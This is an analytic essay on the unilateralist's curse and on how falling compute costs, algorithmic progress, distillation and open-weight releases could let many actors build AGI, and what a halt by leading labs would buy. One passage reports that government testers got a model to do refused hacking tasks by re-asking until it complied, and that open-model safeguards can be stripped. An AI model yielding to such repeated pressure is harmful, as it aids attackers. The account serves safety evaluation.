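Even if every actor wants what is best for humanity, some will go ahead because they misjudge what that is. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and overpay. Similarly, if any member of a group can start a project alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits decides for everyone.

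In their model, a project has a true value *V*, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each of *N* actors estimates *V* with an independent random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. An actor holds back from a harmful project with probability *F*(−*V*), and all *N* do so with probability *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. This is the earlier formula, with *p* equal to 1 − *F*(−*V*).

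Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. A single actor goes ahead 16 percent of the time, and with four actors the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. If the true value is −2, *p* is 2.3 percent, close to the figure in the table, and at least one of fifty actors would go ahead with a very harmful project 68 percent of the time. None of these actors is greedy or reckless, and their estimates are right on average, but the highest estimate tends to get further from the truth as the group grows.

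Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce an enormous explosion. At first he vowed to tell no one, and other scientists may well have made the same choice. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that a German bomb was a greater danger than speaking, and he set off Britain's atomic bomb project by confiding in colleagues. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project. Another example shows that the deciding actor may need little power. In the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

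Opinions about AI vary widely, and the decision to build AGI would fall to someone near the optimistic end rather than someone with the median view that people usually quote from surveys. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. The rest thought the chance was lower. The actors able to build AGI also aren't a random sample of researchers. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who judge a project harmful may never develop the ability to carry it out, which leaves disproportionately many optimists among those who can.

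Well-meaning actors can address this by pooling their evidence, although they may still disagree afterwards, by voting and accepting the result, or by each demanding a wider margin before acting. In one version of the model, an actor should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, and above 1 when there are four. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. They held off until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines for continuing.

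Under such norms, it could be enough to convince an optimistic developer that he is probably mistaken if he is the only one who wants to proceed. An advocate wouldn't also have to convince him that AGI is dangerous. But this works only on people who care about the common good and know how many others have declined, so it won't stop a founder who expects to get rich or a government that intends to ignore the vote.

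Better evidence could also end the problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) proves that the chance that somebody goes ahead approaches certainty as the number of actors grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong anyone can be. If there is such a limit, and the danger is too obvious for even the largest error to hide, nobody goes ahead however many actors there are. This may be the best hope for persuasion with many capable actors, provided the evidence arrives in time.

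The usual objection is that acting alone has often been good for the world. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" their principle would have helped had everyone followed it in the past, since dissenters and whistleblowers brought about much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this admission. But unilateral action may look better in hindsight than it was, because people remember a few great successes better than many small failures. People also survived all of these past mistakes, and they might not survive a mistake with AGI if the first premise of the argument is right.

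Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks society often copes with it already. Many cities could afford to cool the planet by putting sulphates into the stratosphere, but he thinks it very unlikely that one would do so against the rest of the world's objections. International negotiation makes countries share information and lets them overrule weak objectors. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. His example of the cities also depends on the possibility of force, because a national government would soon intervene if one of its cities ignored everyone's objections.

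A growing number of actors also makes it harder to agree on restraint. If a treaty takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it, the most suspicious one can block it. When each signatory is 90 percent likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that all of them ratify is 59 percent with five signatories and about 0.5 percent with fifty. A treaty among many capable actors therefore has to take effect without some of them, and someone then has to deal with those left outside.

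### When actors influence one another

Actors don't really decide independently. They read the same research, copy each other and join alliances.

Shared evidence can make it much more likely that everyone refrains. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that future experiments make the danger plain, and each actor then tries with probability 0.1 percent. If the experiments are ambiguous instead, each tries with probability 19.1 percent. The average is still 2 percent, but the chance that all 500 actors refrain rises from 0.004 percent to about 55 percent. Whenever a common cause moves everyone's *p* up or down together without changing the average, the chance that everyone refrains is at least as high as with independent decisions. The first table therefore understates that chance if actors mostly respond to the same evidence. With 5,000 actors, however, the chance that all refrain is still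 less than 1 percent, because even a 0.1 percent chance per actor makes it likely that at least one will try.

This helps policing less, because attempts now come in bunches. If the experiments are ambiguous, about 95 of the 500 actors try, which would overwhelm a police force that expected ten. Policing failures can also come in bunches, because if one group finds and publishes a way to hide its computing, every other group can use it.

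Shared evidence can also raise the average. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals who each believe their own AGI would be safer than the other's. The worse they think a catastrophe would be, the more reason each has to build AGI first. The paper calls this a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism differs because neither rival needs to have overestimated the benefits of AGI. A warning that makes a developer more afraid of AGI in general may make him even more afraid of his competitor's AGI.

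Imitation is another danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a race model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which a team that cuts safety to improve its chance of winning encourages its rivals to do the same. *To regulate or not* (2019) finds that a larger group of competitors is more likely to contain at least one that develops unsafely, and that this one then wins the race. Imitation increases the number of attempts that police have to stop, but not the chance of a first attempt, because until then there is nothing to imitate. If one of five actors starts and each of the others then follows with probability 50 percent, the police face three attempts on average instead of one.

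One actor's restraint may even make another more likely to try. Suppose that exactly one of 50 actors will try, and each is equally likely to be that one. Each still has a *p* of 2 percent, but the chance that all refrain is zero, compared with 36 percent if they decided independently. Restraint could have this effect if each laboratory that withdrew left a more valuable market to the rest.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study how laboratories react to one another's restraint. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. When *N* laboratories are racing about equally, restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a surviving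 laboratory is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. The threshold is 3 times with three laboratories and 15 times with five, so as the field grows, restraint by one laboratory is more likely to make the others speed up.

Adding laboratories also changes how hard each one races, which the simple model leaves out by keeping *p* fixed. In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. As laboratories are added, each one takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. The 75 percent is an assumption Gan borrowed from another group's scenario, so these figures are not forecasts. If every extra laboratory instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises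 in every case Gan calculated, up to five laboratories.

In the same model, a common rule for all three laboratories lowers the risk from 75 percent to 6 percent. Laboratories would also slow to that pace if each published its findings immediately, because none could get ahead. But publication would also give those findings to everyone else. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of this calculation, and they may be the main reason not to publish.

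Alliances reduce the number of independent decisions, which Bostrom counts as a benefit of coordination. If each of the 37 governments in the 2020 count decided for all the programmes on its territory, there would be 37 actors instead of 72. With *p* at 2 percent, the chance that all refrain would rise from 23 to 47 percent. But a government can decide for its laboratories only if it can stop the ones that disagree. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that leaving the decision to national law recreates the unilateralist's curse between nations, because the government with the most favourable view of the project is the most likely to allow it.

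## How falling costs make more actors capable

More actors become able to build AGI over time because any given level of AI performance gets cheaper to reach, even as the most advanced models get more expensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the computing bill for GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020 and note that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. But GPT-4 was a much better model, and by 2022 a company called Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price.

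### From money to performance

Pilz and colleagues describe training as converting money into compute, then compute into model performance. If *H* is the first conversion and *A* is the second, then performance = *A*(*H*(dollars)). *H* improves when chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and *A* improves when researchers find ways to get a better model from the same arithmetic. Since both improve, the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling.

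Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They illustrate it with a large developer, a smaller company and an individual, whose budgets never change. At first none of them can train a model with some new ability. A few improvements later the large developer can, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. (The large developer's money also goes further than before, so it may stay ahead.)

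Image recognition is a strong historical example of falling costs. Training a model to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Two measured trends account for most of this drop. Chips used for AI doubled their performance per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is a fourfold improvement over four years. Better methods halved the compute needed for the task about every nine months, which is a 40-fold reduction over the same period. Together, these trends imply a 160-fold fall in cost, close to the actual fall of roughly 200-fold, and better methods contributed more than better chips.

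ImageNet is a narrow task, and AGI may not get cheaper at the same speed. The hardware trend is steadier than the trend in algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper, still uses a similar hardware rate, about 1.5x a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress for language models differ enormously.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

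The most widely used figure, about 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only pretraining and uses about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. The paper relates each model's errors in predicting text to its size, amount of training data and date, and counts any improvement that size and data don't explain as algorithmic progress. By this measure, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for this halving time, or 6.3x to 1.8x a year.

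*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability score falls by a factor of about 6 each year. The paper combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single score, *C*, and relates it to training compute, *F*, by the formula *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*. The parameter *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures how good the developer's methods are. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). The paper's estimates of 0.168 for *k* and 0.297 for the yearly Δ*b* give a factor of about 6.

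The weak point is *k*, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only twelve models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The first generation implies progress of 5x a year, Llama 2 implies 4x, and Llama 3.1 implies 20x. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

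The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of benchmarks and, at each level, fitted a line to the models that set a new low for training compute. The weighted average of the slopes was a reduction of about 60x a year, and the median was 16x. For the following year he expected about 20x, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

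Scher's question is closest to the one that matters for latecomers, but he fits some of his trend lines to very few models. One of these lines implies progress of 30,000x a year, as Anson Ho, who worked on both of the lower estimates, points out in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Ho also gives an example of how this method can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If compute requirements fell that much every month, they would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

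Ho's best guess is 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x, though he admits the guess could easily change. As a check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and does much better on a broad exam. That comparison implies 2x to 5x a year. Overall, the evidence makes a rate of several times a year fairly credible, but doesn't settle whether it is closer to 3x or 20x.

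### What the estimates may be measuring

All of these estimates lack data. Companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and there is hardly any public information on compute used after pretraining, when developers now teach models to reason. Companies also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism, because the models do get better at other things too. The researcher Parker Whitfill makes a more serious criticism. He says the 2024 estimate treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date, and that correcting this could lower the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

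Much of the progress also comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using each year's published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer methods by a factor of 3.7. Better data counts as algorithmic progress as defined here, but it spreads differently from published methods, which anyone can copy, because a company can keep its data to itself.

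Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can save even more. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original BERT model's capabilities with only 3 percent of its training compute, excluding the compute used to train the original. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation also explains most of a separate estimate of about 3x a year, based on the falling price of using models. If so, that estimate agrees with the 2024 one largely by coincidence.

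A latecomer can distil an AGI only if somebody has already built one. If the leading developers all stop before that point, latecomers can learn only from the strongest models that already exist. Scher's estimate of 16x to 60x includes gains from distillation, so it is probably too high if the leaders hold back, though it may be about right if one company builds AGI and others follow.

### Whether small actors gain as much as large ones

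*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the measured gains may be available only to developers who train at large scale. The researchers removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to do equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Together, the improvements they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older design replaced by the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total for 2012 to 2023 to about 76x, whereas the 2024 estimate implies 22,000x for the same period.

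They attribute most of the gap to the transformer's advantage growing with the size of the training run. In their experiments, the advantage was about 8x at one level of performance and 29x at a higher one. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets gave about 350x. The switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

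For small training runs, 76x over eleven years is only about 1.5x a year. Patel and Han found a similar rate, 1.57x, in their own small models. But both results come from experiments far below the scale of modern AI. Gundlach and colleagues trained nothing larger than 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Ho calls their extrapolation across five orders of magnitude "heroic". Their study also covers methods only up to 2023, before reasoning models became common.

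An actor trying to build AGI will probably train at large scale, and so will get the transformer's full advantage. But the first AGI's developer will already have had that advantage. Once AGI exists, its price can fall only if someone finds methods or data better than the ones that built it. The historical rate of algorithmic progress can be misleading here. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of growing models appears to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all after a single gain of 2x when compared with ordinary transformers. If a large part of the well-known 3x rate came from companies reaching the scale at which old inventions help more, the price of AGI could fall more slowly than that.

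Direct measurements at a fixed level of performance suggest otherwise. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute needed to reach a modest score on a broad exam fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when small developers were included. At the top of the range, however, greater compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The declines at modest scores may therefore be a poor guide to the cost of AGI, which by definition requires much higher performance.

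The past advantage of large training runs may also partly reflect what researchers chose to work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has strongly favoured large scale, but suggests that developers facing a lasting shortage of compute might keep finding better ways to use small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Latecomers with little money have a strong incentive to look for such methods.

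### From cost to a number of actors

Nobody knows what AGI will cost, because nobody has built it and it may need methods that don't exist yet. The calculation below assumes, for illustration, that the first successful training run costs $1 billion.

If chips double their performance per dollar every two years, they improve by a factor of about 1.41 a year. With algorithmic progress of 3x a year, the cost of the same run falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, and the $1 billion run costs $1 million after 4.8 years. The same drop takes 3.2 years with algorithmic progress of 6x a year, 2.1 years at 20x, and 9.2 years at the 1.5x that Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results imply.

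To turn these costs into a number of actors, suppose that a state can spend 0.1 percent of its annual output on one training run, and a firm 3 percent of its annual revenue. About 20 countries have an annual output above $1 trillion, so they could afford a $1 billion run. So could about 500 firms, because the smallest company on Fortune's Global 500 list has revenue of a little over $30 billion. For smaller firms, the table's figures are based on the assumption that ten times as many firms qualify when the revenue threshold is ten times lower. Firm sizes follow this pattern only roughly, so the last two figures for firms are very approximate.

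| Cost of the run | Years until then at 1.5x | At 3x | At 6x | At 20x | States that could pay | Firms that could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 500 |
| $100 million | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 70 | 5,000 |
| $10 million | 6.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 150 | 50,000 |
| $1 million | 9.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 180 | 500,000 |

If a determined government spent ten times the assumed share, about 70 countries could afford the $1 billion run on the first day. Raising the cost of the first AGI to $100 billion would delay every date in the table by only 3.2 years if algorithmic progress is 3x a year, and by 1.4 years if it is 20x. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore matters about as much as the starting price, and it is nearly as uncertain.

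These counts far overestimate how many actors could build AGI. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Under the same assumptions, about 70 states and 5,000 firms could have paid that in 2023. Yet Mertens and colleagues listed ten main developers of language models, and tried adding three more as a check. Most of the 5,000 firms had no interest in building such a model, but most, such as a supermarket chain with $100 million to spare, couldn't have built one anyway.

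The price of a single training run also leaves out salaries, failed attempts and earlier experiments. The cost of running the finished model is less of an obstacle. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An actor that can train an AGI could almost certainly afford to run it, unless AGI needs far more compute per task than today's models.

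### What money does not buy

Export controls can prevent an actor from buying chips that it could easily afford. Barnett points out that a small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, so governments can track where new chips go. Smuggling weakens these controls, and it becomes a bigger problem as dangerous models require fewer chips.

The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how far an actor can get with limited access to chips. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek made up the difference with better methods. But its most effective improvements work best at large scale, so they would have done less for a group with only a few hundred chips.

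If export controls let an actor keep its existing chips but stop it from ever buying better ones, only algorithmic progress reduces its costs. When that progress cuts costs 3x a year, a thousandfold fall takes 6.3 years, instead of 4.8 with improving chips. At 20x a year, it takes 2.3 years instead of 2.1. Denying an actor only newer chips therefore delays it little if algorithmic progress is fast. Controls delay it much more if they keep it from having enough chips of any kind.

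Skilled staff are scarce as well. Training across thousands of chips is a difficult engineering problem, and much of the knowledge is secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019, but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers need up to 61 times less compute than others to get the same result, and they conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. A single company's models can also differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40, so good staff don't guarantee an efficient model.

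The table allows a rough estimate of the cost of inexperience. A newcomer who is 61 times less efficient than the best developer must pay $61 million for a run that costs the best developer $1 million. If costs fall 3x a year, the newcomer's cost reaches $1 million in 2.8 years. If they fall 20x a year, it takes 1.2 years. The newcomer might also fail. Barnett adds that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable AI, so a government would find it hard to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But a latecomer needs fewer such people if it is only repeating what others have done, and it might need very few if AI systems learn to do the research.

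Ho writes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, but some data may also take a long time to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to gather. The paper argues that this is unlikely to stop rapid progress, but that data will probably slow it down. Latecomers can save time by using existing models to write training data, which the pioneers could not do.

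Experiments may be the hardest thing for a small actor to afford. After reviewing the history of language models and running small tests, Josephson concluded that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to find and confirm. Some look useless in a small model. The improvements that helped at every scale gave his team a total gain of only about 3.5x, compared with 10x to 50x for the transformer at large scale. A group with a small budget could therefore miss the discoveries that would help it most.

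But a small actor doesn't have to make those discoveries itself. Once a large company has shown that a method works, the small actor only needs to learn what the method is, and the main obstacle is secrecy. Pilz and colleagues say that unpublished methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. An actor can also avoid much of the work by starting from an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to run and alter.

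## Whether the leaders can stay ahead of latecomers

The better chips and methods that let latecomers enter the field also help the leading companies. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on every training run gets a stronger model each year for the same money. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect and expect it to keep the biggest spenders ahead, so those companies will usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. The biggest spenders have also raised their budgets much faster than everyone else, which widens their lead.

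A lead gives developers time to prepare defences. If a company finds that its new model can break into hospital computers, it can use the model to find and fix the weaknesses before anyone else has one as good. But the company has to notice the ability first, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after release. A few may appear first in other developers' models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

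Latecomers can build AGI however far ahead the leaders are, because AGI is a fixed level of ability. Staying ahead therefore protects people only if the leaders' own AGI is safe and can stop or withstand an unsafe one. If safety is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, the leaders will probably cause the catastrophe themselves by building AGI first.

### Whether cheap models converge on the best

MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that the lead will shrink even if the leaders keep raising their spending. They compare a leader whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both developers start at $1,000, and in the paper's model, better chips and methods make each dollar go about 3.9 times further every year for both.

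They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as training compute *C* grows:

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7. Because the exponent is small, ten times more compute removes only about 30 percent of the rest. After *t* years, the meek developer's effective compute has grown by a factor of 3.9ᵗ and the leader's by 14ᵗ, so the gap between them is

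1070 × [(3.9ᵗ*C*₀)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ*C*₀)^(−0.155)]

where *C*₀ is the compute that both started with, about 10²⁰ FLOP. The gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is down to 0.09, although by then the leader is spending some $340 million on a model and the meek developer is still spending $1,000.

The timing of the peak is uncertain. With an older estimate of how loss depends on compute, it comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence for convergence in real models. The best models within a fixed, low price range had been catching up with the best models at any price. But when they sorted models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

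They also doubt that the model fits newer ways of training. Their reasoning relies on all AI models approaching the same limit, perfect prediction of human text. But developers now also train AI models by trial and error and on data written by other models, and these methods may have no such limit.

A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that convergence depends on the measure. The gap always closes eventually on a measure with a maximum, such as an exam score, but on a measure without one it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, which itself barely grows.

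Suppose a leader's model fails at 0.5 percent of the steps in a task and a cheap model fails at 1 percent. On ten-step tasks, they succeed about 95 and 90 percent of the time. If both failure rates fall a hundredfold, both models succeed more than 99.8 percent of the time, and hardly anyone would pay extra for the better one on tasks that short. But the difference would still matter to someone who wants to hand over very long projects, because the longest task each model can finish half the time would grow from 138 and 69 steps to about 13,900 and 6,900.

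Chess shows both results at once. Large computers still beat small ones, but any budget smartphone can beat the world champion.

The smartphone is the relevant comparison for the argument about holdouts. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some abilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, do most of their harm once a model passes a threshold. Cheap models will eventually pass any such threshold, and AGI is a threshold too. Other quantities, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly, may have no maximum, so the leaders could keep an advantage in defence long after they have lost their monopoly on AGI. The gap between leaders and latecomers may also widen for years before it closes.

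### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure because anyone can test them. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch combined many benchmarks into one score. To measure the lag on a given day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better.

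This test is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it wins in only 5 percent of resampled comparisons. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also finds that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so the average gap of 8 points implies a lag of about seven months.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's best model from February. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got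 only as far as Anthropic's best model from November 2025.

Newer figures have since appeared in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

| Comparison | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
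| AISI, hacking | First half of 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Epoch, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The true lag may be longer. Developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively for public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that those benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also keep some of their strongest models private, so outsiders can't test them. But the lag could also be shorter, because AISI's testers didn't try every method of improving the open models' performance.

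Companies' own scores deserve less trust. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in Z.ai's own tests, its next model, GLM-5.3, had beaten the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at finding known security flaws. In October, Epoch placed the same model six to seven months behind.

Most of this evidence fits a lag of four to eight months, and the lag has stayed within a few months of that range since 2023. If the leaders built AGI and the pattern held, someone would probably publish an equivalent system within a year.

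### Ways around the cost of training

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

Publishing a model is also permanent. AISI notes that users can strip out its safeguards and share copies, which the developer can't withdraw. The safeguards still in DeepSeek's V4-Pro barely slowed AISI's testers. When the model refused some of the hacking tasks, they asked again until it complied.

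A company that keeps its weights secret can still lose some of its advantage through distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers customers receive. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho notes that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of output, whereas researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion.

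Distillation works less well for very small models. On a difficult science exam, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled model of nearly the same size scored 62.1 percent, and one about 25 times smaller scored 33.8 percent. The smaller distilled model kept most of R1's ability at mathematics, scoring 83.9 percent against R1's 97.3, so a distilled model can look much stronger on one test than it is overall. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less.

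Theft gives an actor the whole model. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A company can choose not to publish its model and can hinder distillation by restricting who uses it, but a secret AGI would still be a set of files that someone could copy. The thief would need only enough chips to run it.

If the leading companies stop short of AGI, however, none of these methods can take latecomers further than the leaders' last models.

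### How much time a halt buys

When the leaders stop, their lead stops growing, but the cost of matching their last models keeps falling. In the MIRI report *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up, probably in a couple of years.

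These estimates come from public comparisons of existing models. A rough calculation from the rates in the MIT model gives similar numbers. If the leader stopped advancing and a follower's budget grew as fast as the leader's used to, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in about ten months, and one with a thousandth would take 2.6 years. If their budgets never grew, they would need 1.7 and 5.1 years respectively. Distillation could shorten all of these times.

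After catching up with the leaders' last models, a follower would still have to build AGI, and Scher and colleagues say they don't know how long that would take. The total delay depends on how fast the follower moves once nobody is ahead of it. Suppose the leaders stop when they are *T* years from AGI, the nearest follower is *L* years behind them, and it then progresses at *s* times the leaders' old speed. The follower builds AGI after (*L* + *T*)/*s* years, whereas the leaders would have built it after *T* years. The table assumes *T* is three years.

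| Follower's speed after the halt | Delay if it was six months behind | Delay if it was two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the leaders' old speed | 6 months | 2 years |
| Half | 4 years | 7 years |
| A quarter | 11 years | 17 years |

If the follower keeps up its old speed, a halt by the leaders delays AGI only by the follower's original lag, however far away AGI was. If the follower slows to half speed, the delay is longer and depends on how early the leaders stop. With AGI three years away and the follower six months behind, the halt would delay AGI by four years, eight times the lag. With AGI only six months away, the same follower would need two years to reach it, so the delay would be 18 months.

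### Whether the followers would slow down too

Critics of MIRI's estimates can point out that followers depend on the leaders for ideas, models and chips, so a halt would slow the followers too. The steady lag since 2023 could mean either that the followers have relied on the leaders in this way or that they are just as good at research and started a little later.

Good evidence suggests that the leaders' discoveries help latecomers. Ho observes that many of the most notable advances, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. In biology, a small academic team with limited information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Knowing that something is possible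 helps a great deal. Without leaders to follow, a company would have to try ideas that might not work and would have no stronger model to distil.

But the followers also do their own research. DeepSeek invented methods that others have adopted, and MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could just copy. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives skill as the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results. A research group at Tsinghua University released the first GLM model in 2021, two years after Z.ai was founded, and Z.ai has worked on this line of models for longer than almost anyone in the industry.

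The followers' supply of chips might even improve if American companies stopped training. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together, and Ho thinks compute is the main thing holding such companies back. After a halt, the owners of the American companies' data centres would want new customers. Chinese companies already rent chips through the cloud and smuggle them, so a halt that didn't also cover sales and rentals could give them more compute than they have now. But in the longer run, chipmakers might improve their products more slowly without the leaders' orders.

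Researchers could move as well. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some would presumably leave if their employers gave up the work they came to do.

The slower pace in 2026 was a very weak test of whether the leaders can stay ahead. Axios reported that Chinese laboratories were "forging ahead" while some American ones delayed releases over security risks. But those delays lasted weeks, and others could still learn from the American companies' existing models and discoveries.

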